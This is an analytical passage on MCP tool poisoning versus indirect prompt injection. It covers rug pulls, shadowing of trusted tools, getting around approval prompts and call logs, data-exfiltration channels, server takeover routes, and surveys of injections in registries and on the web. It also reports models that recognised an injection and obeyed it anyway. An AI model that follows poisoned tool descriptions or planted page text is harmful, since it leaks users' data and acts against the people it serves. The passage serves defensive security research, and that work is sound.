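Zero-click is about what the user does, and zero-invocation is about what the agent calls. An attack can have either property without the other.

| Attack | Must the agent fetch something to receive the attacker's text? | Must the user click or approve anything during the task? |
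|---|---|---|
| Line jumping | No, the definition is already loaded | The command, unless the host runs commands automatically |
| Redirected email | No, the definition is already loaded | The email, if the host asks for approval |
| EchoLeak | Yes, Copilot must retrieve the email | No |
| Malicious GitHub issue | Yes, the agent must read the issue | Each call, unless the user has chosen "Always Allow" |

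Line jumping is both zero-invocation and zero-click in an editor that runs commands without asking. But the user first had to install the malicious server, while a victim of EchoLeak only had to receive an email.

### What an idle tool still needs

A definition is only text, so a poisoned tool that is never called can cause harm only through the agent's other tools. If the only other tool reports the weather, there is little to misuse. Trail of Bits' example depends on a tool that runs commands, and Invariant Labs' on one that sends email. Li and colleagues assume that the attacker can look through a legitimate server's tools in advance and pick a powerful one.

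A poisoned description can also do harm through a reader who acts on what the agent writes. Trail of Bits gives two examples. The description could lead a coding assistant to suggest code with subtle security flaws, which the programmer then uses, or it could make an assistant leave out certain warnings when engineers ask about security alerts. Neither attack requires a tool call, but both fail if the reader checks the code or looks at the alerts directly.

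Trail of Bits' third example is overstated. It describes a model that silently copies any code the user shares to the attacker without an explicit tool call, but a model cannot send anything by itself. EchoLeak shows that data can get out without a tool, because the program that displays the model's reply may contact an outside address on its own. If the program doesn't do this and the agent has no tool that can send data, the code does not reach the attacker.

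The attacker also has to write the description without knowing what the user will ask, so it has to suit many possible requests. It must refer to tools the user has, since an instruction about an email tool is useless if the user doesn't have one. The tool's definition must also be in the agent's context, which deferred tool loading can sometimes prevent.

The model may also refuse. In Shaikh and Montaruli's test, Claude Opus 4.8 explicitly refused 223 times, citing the poisoned description as its reason. But a model can recognise an attack and still comply. Claude Sonnet 5 fell for only ten attacks in total, and in four of them it identified the text as a prompt injection before making the harmful call.

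### Approval prompts and call logs

MCP's safety principles require the user's consent before a host invokes any tool. Trail of Bits argues that line jumping bypasses this protection because the malicious text takes effect before any invocation. This holds for the poisoned tool, which never triggers a consent prompt. The user can still get a prompt for the call that does the damage, but it shows the name of a trusted tool, called for a task the user requested.

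In the email experiment, the only sign of trouble was the recipient's address. A user who read it could have stopped the attack, provided that the host displayed the field in full. In the first experiment, Cursor did not show the addition tool's full input. Line jumping is harder to catch because the user has to understand the command. Trail of Bits notes that people tend to use AI assistants for tasks at the edge of their expertise, where they are unlikely to notice a harmful addition to a plausible command.

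Agno, an agent framework, can ask the user for confirmation before a tool runs. Shaikh and Montaruli point out that this lets the user check the action but not what led to it. The user can see that the agent wants to send an email, but not that the description of a tool for adding numbers determined the address.

Standing permissions make this worse. If a user always allows a trusted email tool, the permission covers every later call, including those that a malicious definition has altered. Beretta and colleagues add that hosts do not always ask for approval before running their own built-in tools, such as a GitHub Copilot tool that searches the text of a project's files. An attacker can direct the agent to such tools to avoid the approval prompt.

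Blocking only the malicious server's tools also does not help. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally models an agent that loses access to some tools after reading untrusted text. If the agent loses access only to the server that supplied the malicious description, shadowing still works, because the harmful call goes to the trusted server.

Call logs can also miss these attacks. In Invariant Labs' email experiment, Cursor's log showed the changed recipient only in the arguments of the call. Wang and colleagues write that such attacks leave "no behavioral trace to monitor", which is too strong as a general claim. If a user asks for a new folder and the agent reads an SSH key, the tool name in the log is already suspicious. If the agent sends an email to the wrong address, a log that records arguments contains the evidence. Only an attack that works entirely through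 the agent's reply, such as insecure code advice, leaves nothing in a log of tool calls.

In all of these cases, the log doesn't show the cause. After the GitHub attack, by contrast, an investigator could find the call that fetched the malicious issue, read the text it returned and see that the agent's behaviour changed afterwards. After the email attack, the log would contain one call to a trusted tool and no mention of the addition tool. To find the source, the investigator would need a copy of the tool definitions that were in the context at the time, because the server may have changed them since.

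## How long each attack lasts

How long an attack lasts depends on whether the attacker's text returns in later conversations and whether it still influences the model after many other tool calls in the same conversation. A poisoned tool definition usually returns and a malicious page usually doesn't, although deferred tool loading has narrowed this difference. A poisoned definition can stay in the model's context throughout a conversation and still have almost no effect late in it.

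### The life of a tool definition

After a user adds an MCP server, the host application keeps it in a configuration file until somebody removes or disables it. *Connect Claude Code to tools via MCP*, from the manual for Anthropic's coding agent, describes three scopes for such an entry. A server with local scope, the default, loads for one user in one project, and a server with user scope loads in all of that user's projects. Project scope puts the entry in a file that a team shares through version control, so one person's choice can give every colleague's agent the same tools. Claude Code asks each person to approve a project-scoped server in interactive sessions, but loads it without asking in non-interactive runs and cloud sessions, where it cannot show the prompt.

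The configuration file contains the server's address or the command that starts it. The server supplies the tool definitions and can send different text each time the host requests the list.

Under the July 2026 specification, a server suggests how long clients should keep its tool list. Model Context Protocol's *Caching* (2026) says that once this period has passed, a client should fetch the list again only when it next needs it. The official Python toolkit for building servers sets the period to zero by default, according to Model Context Protocol's *Caching hints*, so a client should consider the list out of date immediately. Clients may ignore the suggested period.

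A long caching period delays a malicious change, but it delays a correction just as much. If an intruder alters a tool description on an honest server and the owner restores it, clients that cached the altered list can keep using it until the period ends. A client that cannot reach the server to fetch a new list may keep using the old one for longer. Claude Code, for example, keeps the tools it last fetched when a refresh fails. A server can also mark its list as public, which lets a shared gateway store the list and pass it to other users, so an altered list could reach people whose own clients never contacted the server while it was compromised.

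Claude Code also has an optional cache that saves remote servers' tool lists between sessions. With the cache on, Claude Code loads the saved list and connects to a server only when the model first calls one of its tools. A poisoned tool that the agent never calls could therefore influence a session even while the malicious server is offline. Anthropic is introducing the cache gradually, and it is off by default for users not yet included.

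### Rug pulls

In a rug pull, a publisher makes a tool malicious after the user has approved it. Invariant Labs described the problem in its first notice on tool poisoning. Some clients ask the user to approve a server's tools at installation, but the server can send a different description afterwards. Invariant Labs compared this to the Python Package Index, a public library of software, where an attacker can upload a package and later add harmful code to it.

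The addition tool from the Cursor attack could at first be described only as adding two numbers, and a careful user who read that description would find nothing wrong. A month later, the server could return the version with hidden instructions. The user would have made no new decision, and the configuration file entry would not have changed. Sessions before the change would be safe, but every later session that loaded the new definition would be exposed.

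The Model Context Protocol's current specification lets a tool list change over time, since honest servers add tools and improve descriptions, and lets it differ between users with different permissions. The list must not differ from one connection to another, or change as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) presents the rule about connections as new in the July release. The rule makes honest servers more predictable, but a malicious server can break it, and an ordinary rug pull doesn't need to, because the list may still change over time.

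A server can also notify clients that its list has changed, so that they fetch the new one before their copy expires. Under the July specification, a server must not send a client any type of notice that the client has not requested (Model Context Protocol, 2026). An attacker doesn't depend on these notices, because a client that never receives one will normally fetch the list again eventually, so they mainly affect how soon a change arrives.

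Hosts handle notices of changed tools differently. When Claude Code receives one, it refreshes the server's tools automatically, without the user having to reconnect. With servers on the new version of the protocol, it receives notices over a stream it holds open. If the stream keeps closing, Claude Code may wait about six hours before reopening it, and until then it uses the last list it fetched. In a feature request on Cursor's forum, *MCP: notifications/tools/list_changed not acted on mid-session*, a user reported that Cursor's command-line program ignored such notices and did not fetch the list again until the user restarted the session. If that is still the case, a rug pull would reach Claude Code mid-conversation, but would reach Cursor's command-line program only in the next session.

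A tool's description can change mid-conversation, so the attacker's text in tool poisoning is not always there from the start. For example, C₁ to C₈ might contain the harmless description and C₉ the malicious one. The agent's early plan would then be sound, as in the GitHub attack, even though the attack is tool poisoning.

Invariant Labs also pointed out that a server can combine a rug pull with shadowing, so that the user approves a harmless tool and the log later contains only calls to trusted tools. Trail of Bits recommended that hosts alert the user whenever a tool's description changes. A closely related defense is pinning, which means accepting only the exact version the user approved.

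A web page can also change after someone has checked it. For example, the author of a harmless GitHub issue can later add malicious instructions to it. But users rarely approve individual pages in advance, so an attacker usually has no earlier approval to exploit.

### The life of retrieved text

Once the agent has fetched a malicious page, the page's text normally stays in the history for the rest of that conversation. A new conversation starts with an empty history, so the page has no influence unless the agent reads it again. If the user returns to the old conversation, the page is still in its history.

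Some hosts remove retrieved text sooner. An application that trims old history to save space can drop the page mid-conversation, but it still sends the tool definitions with every request. Claude Code saves tool results above a certain size to a file on disk and keeps only a reference to it in the conversation, so a payload deep inside a long document might never reach the model unless the agent opens the file.

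The page can last much longer than the conversation. The issue on the Pac-Man repository would have stayed open until somebody closed it, and each new request to look through the open issues could have led the agent to read it again. In the EchoLeak attack, the email would have stayed in the employee's mailbox, where Copilot could retrieve it for any question that seemed related. The chance of a second exposure depends on what the user asks and how the agent searches, while a poisoned definition that the host loads at the start reaches the agent regardless.

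Retrieved text can also outlive its conversation if the agent saves it to a memory or settings file that later sessions load.

### What deferred tool loading changes

In April 2025, Trail of Bits wrote that a client adds the full tool description to the model's context as soon as it connects to a server. This was a fair description of hosts at the time, and it supports the common claim that a poisoned definition affects every session. But several widely used products now defer tool loading by default, so connecting to a server no longer guarantees that the model receives the definition.

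By default, Claude Code starts a session by loading only the names of MCP tools and the servers' instructions (a short text in which each server's author explains when its tools are useful). The model searches for anything else it needs. In some cases, such as on some cloud platforms and with older models, Claude Code loads everything at the start. Anthropic's Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, also has tool search on by default.

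GitHub added deferred loading to Copilot in Visual Studio Code with its April and early May releases (GitHub, 2026). GitHub says Copilot CLI loads every tool definition when there are fewer than roughly 30 tools and uses tool search above that. A user with one malicious server and few other tools therefore still gets the poisoned definition in every session, while a user with many servers may not.

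Cursor, the host in the original attack, now copies the descriptions of MCP tools to a folder. The agent receives the tool names and a prompt to look tools up when a task calls for them. If the agent looks up a tool by opening a file in that folder, the description presumably reaches the model as a tool result, as a web page does. A poisoned description could then carry less authority than it did in 2025, though how much less would depend on how the model treats files from that folder.

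The products also differ in what the model receives before any search, and this matters more for security than whether the maker calls the feature "deferred".

| Product | When it defers MCP tools | What the model has before a search |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | By default, with exceptions for some platforms and models | Tool names and server instructions |
| GitHub Copilot CLI | By default, above roughly 30 tools and on supported models | That the tools exist and roughly what they are for |
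| Cursor | For MCP tools generally | A small amount of text, including tool names |
| OpenAI's Responses API | When the developer turns it on | The server's name and description |
| Hermes Agent | When the user turns it on | Three general tools for finding and using the others |

OpenAI's interface has an important exception: when a developer defers a single function, its name and description stay in the context, and OpenAI mostly holds back only the parameter schema. This kind of deferral doesn't keep out malicious instructions in the description, such as those in the addition tool. Deferring a whole MCP server hides the details of its tools. OpenAI's newer Agents API does this automatically for MCP tools if the model and provider support tool search. Nous Research, the company behind Hermes Agent, hides more by replacing all the deferred tools with three general ones, but users have to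 turn this on.

Claude Code's server instructions leave a smaller opening of the same kind. The server's publisher writes them, and they can be up to 2 kilobytes long. Malicious text in them would be in the context from the start of each session, without any search. It would not be tool poisoning in the sense used here, because the instructions are not part of a tool definition.

The user also does not fully control deferral. In Claude Code, a user can exempt a server so that its tools always load, but a server can also mark one of its own tools to always load. This option is reasonable for a tool that the model needs in every turn, but a malicious publisher can also use it to request that its tool always load.

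The Model Context Protocol's advice to clients extends the same idea from tools to whole servers. A host could keep a list of servers with short descriptions, connect to one only when the model needs it, and disconnect afterwards. A malicious server that the model never needed then could not send its tool definitions.

Where deferral works as intended, a poisoned definition resembles a malicious page. It enters the context when a task calls for it, stays for the rest of that conversation, and is absent from the next one unless another search finds it. A tool that many tasks seem to need will still come up often, and its publisher can write the description to encourage this.

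### Influence late in a long conversation

Experiments can test whether text that is present still affects the model. Zhou and colleagues did this for a simple poisoned description in a task of 20 rounds. The agent had a legitimate search tool and a malicious tool disguised as a translator. The malicious tool's description contained an instruction to call it whenever retrieved content included a particular piece of corrupted text. The attack therefore needed both the description, which was present from the start, and the corrupted text, which arrived in a tool result.

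Zhou and colleagues varied when the corrupted text appeared. In one version of the task it was in the output of round 1, so the agent could react in round 2. In another it appeared a round later, and so on up to round 20. The versions were otherwise identical, and each contained the corrupted text only once. The researchers ran the agent 20 times for each of the 19 positions and counted how often it called the malicious tool in the round after the text appeared.

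Success fell sharply as the conversation went on. The small model Qwen-2.5-7B failed immediately. The larger Qwen-2.5-72B had limited success in early rounds but quickly dropped to almost zero, and most of the models tested were close to zero in their worst round. The corrupted text was always in the latest tool result, so the decline cannot be due to the model losing track of an old trigger. In later rounds, however, there was more material between the tool's description and the point where the model had to act on it.

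Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model stops mentioning the relevant condition in its reasoning, and so never decides to call the tool. To test this, they started the model's reasoning with a few words noting the corrupted text. Qwen-2.5-7B then called the malicious tool in roughly 90% of runs or more at every position, so the tool's description had evidently remained usable. This supports their explanation, but the intervention is a strong one, because a model that has just noted corrupted text is likely to call a tool that claims to fix it. They also report that an optimised version of the attack, SEAL, remained effective across rounds in seven kinds of multi-round task and transferred between models.

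The measure of persistence they use is strict. They call an attack ε-persistent if, in every round where the condition holds, the agent calls the malicious tool with probability at least ε:

P(aₜ = T_m | Cₜ) ≥ ε for every such round t

Here T_m is the malicious tool. The weakest round determines the result, so an attack that succeeded 60% of the time in rounds 2 to 5 and never afterwards would count as 0-persistent, although most users would consider it dangerous. The measure suits this experiment, where the attacker cannot know when the corrupted text will appear, but it is less suitable for the addition tool, because the theft could happen as soon as the user asked for a sum.

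The measured success rates are also imprecise because each position was tested only 20 times. An attack that failed all 20 times could still have a true success rate of up to about 14% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval). The Qwen-2.5 models date from 2024. Newer models may handle long contexts better, which would help them with the user's task but could also help the attacker.

The experiment also doesn't measure how long a malicious page keeps its influence. Measuring that would take a different test, in which the agent reads the page in round 4 and has the chance to obey in round 15. The page would be closer to the decision than a tool definition at the start of the context, so its influence might fade less, but it would also have less authority. It is also uncertain how long deferred definitions keep their influence, since they enter the conversation late and may benefit from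 being recent.

The decline matters less across conversations than within one. If the host loads the definition at the start of each session, a new session restores the conditions in which it worked best, with a short history and little competing text. A user who opens many short conversations could be more exposed than someone who works all day in a single long one.

### How repeated exposure adds up

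To compare the two attacks over many sessions, let a be the chance that the attack succeeds in a session where the model receives the malicious text. (This a is a probability and has nothing to do with the tool calls aₜ above.) Let r be the share of sessions in which the agent reads the malicious page, and n the number of sessions. If sessions are independent of each other, the chance of at least one success is:

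- 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ for a definition that loads in every session
- 1 − (1 − ra)ⁿ for a page

The page is less likely to succeed in each session because the agent must first read it, with probability r, and then obey it, with probability a.

Suppose that a is 0.2, r is 0.05 and n is 20. The probability that the definition succeeds in at least one of the 20 sessions is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 98.8%. The page has a 1% chance of succeeding in each session, so its probability of succeeding at least once is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18.2%. These values are illustrative, and using the same a for both attacks is a simplification.

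Now suppose that 20% of agents always obey the malicious text and the other 80% never do. A test that runs each agent once would find the same success rate of 20%, but the results over 20 sessions differ greatly. In the first session, the definition succeeds against the 20% of agents that obey, and the next 19 sessions add no more agents. The page succeeds only if the agent is one of the 20% and reads the page at least once in 20 sessions. The probability of reading it is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64.2%, so the page succeeds against 20% × 64.2%, or 12.8%, of agents.

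An intermediate case is probably more realistic than either extreme. If 10% of agents always obey and the others each obey in one session out of nine, the average is still 20%.

| Assumption, with an average success of 20% per exposure | Definition, loaded in all 20 sessions | Page, read in 5% of sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Each exposure is an independent 20% chance | 98.8% | 18.2% |
| 10% of agents always obey, the rest one time in nine | 91.5% | 15.9% |
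| 20% of agents always obey, the rest never | 20% | 12.8% |

The poisoned tool definition's apparent advantage over the poisoned page comes mostly from assuming that sessions are independent. Under that assumption, the definition is more than five times as likely as the page to succeed at least once. If each agent instead always obeys or never does, the definition is about one and a half times as likely to succeed. Repeated exposure helps the attacker only if an agent that resisted in one session might obey in a later one.

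The two extreme rows are also the limits for any mix of agents that averages 20%, provided each agent's sessions are independent. The chance that an agent obeys at least once lies between 20% and 98.8% for the definition and between 12.8% and 18.2% for the page. The more the agents differ, the more exposures go to agents that have already obeyed or never will. The page's range is narrow because an agent seldom reads the page, so few exposures are repeats.

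The test results so far fit neither extreme. Success rates in Shaikh and Montaruli's tests differed widely between models, so a single value of a for all agents is wrong. But GPT-5.5's rates also differed between two sets of *COPEX* runs, which suggests that the same model doesn't always behave the same way. Ordinary use may also vary more than a benchmark, because the user asks for something different each time. However, a model update can change an agent's susceptibility for all later sessions.

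A benchmark that runs each case once cannot distinguish between the rows of the table. To do that, researchers would need to run each agent on the same poisoned tool in many fresh sessions and report how the results vary between agents. Until they do, readers cannot safely compound a published success rate over a user's sessions and conclude that an attack is almost certain to succeed.

With deferred loading, if a search brings up the poisoned definition in a share s of sessions and sessions are independent, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − sa)ⁿ. The 98.8% chance falls only to 87.8% when s is 0.5, but to 18.2%, the same as for the page, when s is 0.05. Deferral therefore helps much more against a tool that the user rarely needs than against one that comes up in half of sessions.

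The chance of at least one success is the right measure for an attack that needs to succeed only once, such as the theft of an SSH key. For an attack that does more damage each time, such as adding a fee to every payment, the expected number of successes is more suitable. That number is the same whether or not the sessions are independent, so over 20 sessions it is na = 4 for the definition and nra = 0.2 for the page in every row of the table. The definition does 20 times as much damage on average, but if only some agents obey, all of it falls on those agents' users.

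## What the attacker must control

Malicious text has no effect until it reaches an agent. To poison a tool definition, the attacker needs a place in the tool list of the user's agent, which usually requires the user's consent or control of a server the user already trusts. To plant instructions in retrieved content, the attacker may need only an email address. The attacker position is what the attacker must control for the text to reach the model, and both attacks have several possible positions.

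### Ways to poison a definition

The most obvious way is to publish a server and get people to install it. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026), a study of risks in open-source MCP servers, cites earlier work which found that malicious servers were easy to create and that many users had difficulty spotting them. Finding users is harder. *Same Name, Different Server* (Kraishan, 2026) collected all 21,643 entries in the official MCP registry in August 2026 and fetched the source code of 14,353. The median server in that group had one star on GitHub (a mark that users give to projects they like), and 7,156 had none, so an unknown publisher with a new server can expect few victims.

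An attacker can give a malicious MCP server a familiar name so that users will install it. In *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) examined MCP servers on npm, the main public library of JavaScript software. They found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "mcp" or "mcp-server", and in 80.6% of the groups the packages had different maintainers. Most of these packages are presumably honest, since several people may write a server for the same service, but users can't tell from the name which one is official.

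An attacker who operates a remote server can change a description without releasing a new version, or send the malicious description only to certain users after they connect. Kraishan found that 370 servers, 4.2% of those with more than one published version, had moved their remote address to a different host while keeping their registry name. Kraishan considers most of the moves routine and calls none of them malicious, but points out that neither the registry nor a client can tell a migration from a takeover. A malicious change of address is probably a greater risk to new users than to the existing users the paper warns about, because a client with the old address in its configuration file will normally keep using that address.

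An attacker who takes over an existing server doesn't have to find users. *MCP-38* lists several routes, including stolen maintainer accounts, compromised build systems and malicious code in the other packages a server depends on. Li and Gao found that an attacker could also use abandoned GitHub account names. GitHub lets anyone claim the name of a deleted account after 90 days, and the new owner can then recreate the old repository at the same address. Registries that only link to GitHub would send users there. Of 1,379 dead links in four registries, 212 led to accounts whose names were free to claim. Another 304 maintainers had changed their account names and left the old ones open. GitHub forwards visitors from an old name only until somebody registers it again.

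Li and Gao also found access tokens (digital keys to a maintainer's account) in the setup examples on one registry, mcp.so. When they repeated the search later, they found only one, which had expired. Kraishan's scanner flagged 425 servers, about 3%, for depending on other packages without fixing their versions, and 39 of the 42 cases Kraishan checked by hand were real. Whoever controls such a package could change the server's behaviour, including its tool descriptions. Neither study reports that an attacker had used any of these weaknesses to take over a server.

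Tampering with a registry would reach the most people, but it requires breaking into the registry or corrupting someone who runs it. The official registry's format has no place for tool definitions, and none of its 72,606 version records contains one. An intruder there could not edit a tool description directly and could only change the package or address that a server's name points to. Registries that also host servers, such as mcp.so and MCP Store, would give an intruder more direct control. The two studies report no confirmed tampering, though Rostamzadeh and colleagues count registries and the software supply chain among the parts of MCP with the weakest defences.

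### Writing something the agent will read

For retrieved-content injection, the attacker only needs to be able to write somewhere the agent will look. Anyone with a free account can open an issue on a public GitHub project, as in the Pac-Man case. A customer can write a review. Anyone who knows an employee's address can send an email, and many calendars also accept invitations from strangers. An attacker can put text on a web page by running a website or commenting on someone else's. None of these attackers has to persuade the user to install anything, although the distinction from tool poisoning is less clear when a web page declares its own tools.

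In indirect prompt injection, the attacker depends on the agent reading the injected text. The attacker can send an email to the victim's mailbox, but the agent may never retrieve it. The agent has to find a web page through a search or a link.

Researchers sometimes assume a stronger attacker than this. *MCP Security Bench (MSB)* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025), a set of tests for agents that use MCP, lets the attacker run a malicious server with several cooperating tools. The attacker also has full access to outside material that the agent retrieves and can insert text into it. This makes it easier to test many attacks together, but few real attackers would have both kinds of control. Someone who opens a GitHub issue, for instance, can add a complaint to a project but can't edit its files.

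### Cost, reach and removal

| Position | What the attacker needs | Whom it reaches | Who can remove the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| New server under its own name | A little code and a listing | People who install it, often nobody | The registry can delist it, but each user must uninstall it |
| Remote server | Hosting and connected users | All connected users, or selected ones | The operator, the hosting company, or each user by disconnecting |
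| Maintainer's account or release channel | A stolen credential, a reclaimed name or a compromised dependency | The server's existing users | The real maintainer, after regaining control |
| Registry record | A way into the registry | People who install through it afterwards | The registry |
| Issue, comment or review | A free account | Agents that read that project or product page | The project's owner or the platform |
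| Email or invitation | The victim's address | The recipient's agent | The recipient or the mail administrator |
| Attacker's own web page | A website | Any agent that visits | The attacker or the hosting company |

An email gives the attacker the most precise choice of victim. The sender can pick one employee at one company and write about a subject that person is likely to ask an assistant about. The publisher of a server can choose only a type of victim. For example, the publisher of an email server can expect its users to have emails worth reading, but doesn't know in advance who those users will be. The operator of a remote server can become more selective once users have connected and, if the server requires a login, identified themselves.

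A server usually reaches each of its users repeatedly, because they keep it installed. An attacker who takes over an established server gains this repeated access to its existing users, and a well-placed takeover could affect more people in a day than a malicious issue would in a year. But the most widely used servers also have the most people looking at their code. A malicious issue or email reaches only one project or person, though the attacker can send a thousand more with almost no effort.

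The attacker is hard to trace in both attacks. Outside authors can use throwaway accounts, but their text usually stays where they put it. A software package also leaves a public copy with an account name attached, but if the attacker took over the account, the name is that of an innocent maintainer. The operator of a remote server leaves the least evidence, because the malicious description exists only on that server and in the contexts of the agents that received it. The operator can restore the harmless version before anyone looks.

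### Getting the data out

An attacker who wants to steal data also needs a way to receive it, and a malicious server provides one. The server's owner receives whatever the agent puts in the arguments of a call, including the contents of the private files in the Cursor attack. Zhang and colleagues also test a less conspicuous method, which they call an out-of-scope parameter. The tool asks for something it doesn't need, such as the name of the language model, and the agent supplies it. Models fill in parameters whenever they use a tool, so the definition doesn't need to include an order or pretext, and a filter that searches descriptions for suspicious commands would find little.

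In some hosts, a malicious server may receive a call even when the model chose another server's tool. Li and Gao connected Cursor to two servers that each had a tool called send_email. The model selected one of them, and Cursor ran the other. Both servers belonged to the researchers and the mix-up was harmless, but a malicious server in the position of the one Cursor ran could have received an email that the model tried to send through a trusted server. Cursor acknowledged the behaviour and classed it as a functional issue, which suggests that, unlike the researchers, it did not consider it a security problem.

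If the agent never calls the poisoned tool, that tool receives no arguments, so the attacker needs a trusted tool to send them the data, as in the email redirected to the attacker's address. A local server is the exception, since its own code can often read files and contact the internet.

An attacker who only writes an issue or email does not control a server in the agent's tool list, so they need another way to get the data out. The GitHub attack used a public pull request, EchoLeak used the address of an image, and ShadowLeak used a web address that the agent visited. Each attack relied on something the agent or its host could already do. The data would not have leaked if the agent could neither write in public nor contact new addresses.

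A website's owner can steal data from a visiting agent more easily than someone who leaves a comment on the site, because the owner's web server records every address that a visitor requests. Some owners already use these records against unwanted AI visitors. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) reports 598 hidden instructions on 18 hosts that act as traps, for example by getting an agent to contact an outside address and so reveal itself. A thief could use the same method to get private data by having the agent add it to the address.

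Many attacks don't need a channel for sending data to the attacker. If an agent deletes files, pays the wrong person or recommends a bad product, the harm happens when it acts. An attacker who only writes content that the agent retrieves can attempt these attacks, provided that the agent has the necessary tools or somebody trusts its answer.

### Poisoned descriptions in the registries

Li and Gao, and separately Kraishan, searched registries for poisoned descriptions. Li and Gao collected 67,057 entries from six registries and screened the descriptions in four of them. Their filter looked for phrases telling a model to disregard earlier instructions and for labels meant to attract its attention. It flagged 18 servers. Most were proofs of concept, including a deliberately vulnerable server for teaching. Five others contained instructions to use another tool, apparently written in good faith.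 For example, the description of a tool for listing emails included an instruction to use a second tool to mark a message as handled.

Kraishan's later search of the official registry found no poisoned descriptions in 14,353 servers. The scanner looked for the emphatic labels used in published attacks and for instructions to override earlier ones, hide actions from the user or read credential files first. Kraishan puts the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for the share of poisoned servers at 0.027%, or about one in 3,700, but notes that the scanner would miss disguised instructions.

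The true limit is probably higher, because the scanner recovered tool definitions from only 4,238 of the 13,051 repositories that Kraishan fetched. If only those count, the same formula gives an upper limit of about 0.09%, or one repository in 1,100. It is also unclear how well the scanner detects poisoning. Kraishan checked 42 findings by hand for each of the other seven types of weakness, but the scanner reported no tool poisoning to check.

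Both studies examined source code, and Kraishan did not run any servers or contact remote ones. Either search would miss an operator who keeps a harmless description in the public code and sends a different one to connected agents. The results therefore apply mainly to servers that people install from public code, where few attackers seem to have copied the published demonstrations, and provide little evidence about remote servers.

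### The postmark-mcp package

In September 2025 the security company Koi reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through the mail service Postmark, was copying users' emails to its publisher. The package did not need a poisoned description to do this. It is the best-documented malicious MCP server in real use, and Koi called it the first seen in the real world.

Postmark had a genuine server of the same name on GitHub. According to SC Media's *Open-source MCP server package caught stealing emails*, the publisher copied the genuine code and added a single line that blind-copied the publisher on every email. Koi found that versions 1.0.0 to 1.0.15 worked properly and that the only change in version 1.0.16 was the added line. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), a record in a public database of software vulnerabilities, also dates the malicious behaviour to that version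 and classifies it as malicious code.

The malicious behavior was in the server's code, so this was not tool poisoning. The agent called the tool with the right recipient and text, and the code added the hidden copy before passing the email on. No instruction about the copy entered the model's context, and a model immune to prompt injection would have sent the same emails. The Stack's *Postmark MCP dupe was quietly sending emails to a third-party* describes the line as having "told agents" to add the copy, which would make it tool poisoning, but the other accounts contradict this. Koi's article adds to the confusion. It correctly explains that the AI can't detect the copy, but elsewhere it describes a hypothetical case in which a tool tells the AI to send everything to a random address and the AI does so.

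The update was a rug pull for anyone who had installed an earlier version. Like a tool poisoner, the publisher controlled a server that people had installed, but chose a method that worked with every model and left no suspicious sentence in the tool description. Publishers of local servers will often have this choice, which may partly explain why the registry searches found so little.

Koi's estimates of the damage need some caution because the company describes them as guesswork and sells a product that screens such packages. It reported 1,500 downloads a week, guessed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were sending between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day to the publisher. Paubox, a company that sells secure email, reports a total of 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, and download counts can include automated copying.

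According to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the publisher uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version on 17 September. If so, all fifteen harmless versions appeared within about two days, and users trusted the package mostly because of its borrowed name and code. Koi also describes the tool as having earned trust over a long period before it became malicious, but these dates don't support that.

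The developer had published under a real name, and Koi traced where the emails were sent to what appeared to be another of the developer's projects. When Koi asked for an explanation, the developer did not reply and deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but copies already on users' machines kept sending emails to the publisher until users removed them.

### Injections on live web pages

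Planted instructions are easier to find on the open web than in tool registries. Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion addresses from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for almost 4,000 known phrases. After checking the matches, they confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages across 285 hosts. Adding data from two sources that scan the internet for servers brought the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts.

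In the Common Crawl sample, this is about 8 in every million pages and 11 in every million hosts. If poisoned MCP servers were as rare as these hosts, a search of 14,353 servers would find 0.16 of them on average, so it would most likely find none. Kraishan's count of zero is therefore no evidence that poisoned definitions are rarer than injections on the web, because the web sample is much larger and so more likely to include rare cases.

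Site operators, who control their pages, placed 80.6% of the web injections in the Common Crawl sample. Another 17.6% were in material that a platform hosts for others, such as job advertisements, and only 1.8% were in comments and other user contributions. Outsiders do write injections on other people's pages, as with the GitHub issue, but this is uncommon on the pages that Common Crawl covers.

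Few of the authors want to steal anything. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the full set by purpose, with some injections in more than one category:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Make the AI produce nonsense or otherwise disrupt it | 8,894 |
| Protect personal or copyrighted material from reuse | 4,093 |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 |
| Override the task, with no clear aim | 2,632 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 |
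| Obtain secrets or hidden instructions | 13 |

Nine of the last 13 asked for the AI's system prompt and four for other secrets. One reason may be that most of these pages are aimed at crawlers and search tools, which seldom hold private data. The promotional group includes 48 attempts to make the AI favour a job candidate and 502 demands for positive reviews. These attackers don't need a channel for getting data out, because they succeed if the AI repeats their claims.

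Many of the injections would not reach a typical agent. About half are in HTTP headers, which a web server sends along with a page, and a tool that returns only the page's text would leave them out.

The injections also tend to stay up. Most of the affected pages in Common Crawl had an archived copy from a year earlier, and 65.8% of those copies already contained an injection. That figure doesn't count injections that disappeared in the meantime. By January 2026, 1,583 of the 4,608 injections in the pages' HTML elements (34%) had disappeared, for instance because a job advertisement had closed.

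Google reported a similar mixture in April 2026. Its researchers searched Common Crawl for known patterns and, according to SecurityWeek, used Gemini and human reviewers to remove false positives. They found pranks, attempts to keep AI agents away, search-engine promotion, helpful guidance and some malicious instructions. Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web* quotes them as saying that most of those who wrote the injections seemed to be individuals running experiments or pranks. The researchers also measured a 32% rise in the malicious category between November 2025 and February 2026. Khodayari and colleagues point out that Google gave no overall prevalence, so it is hard to tell how many pages the rise represents.

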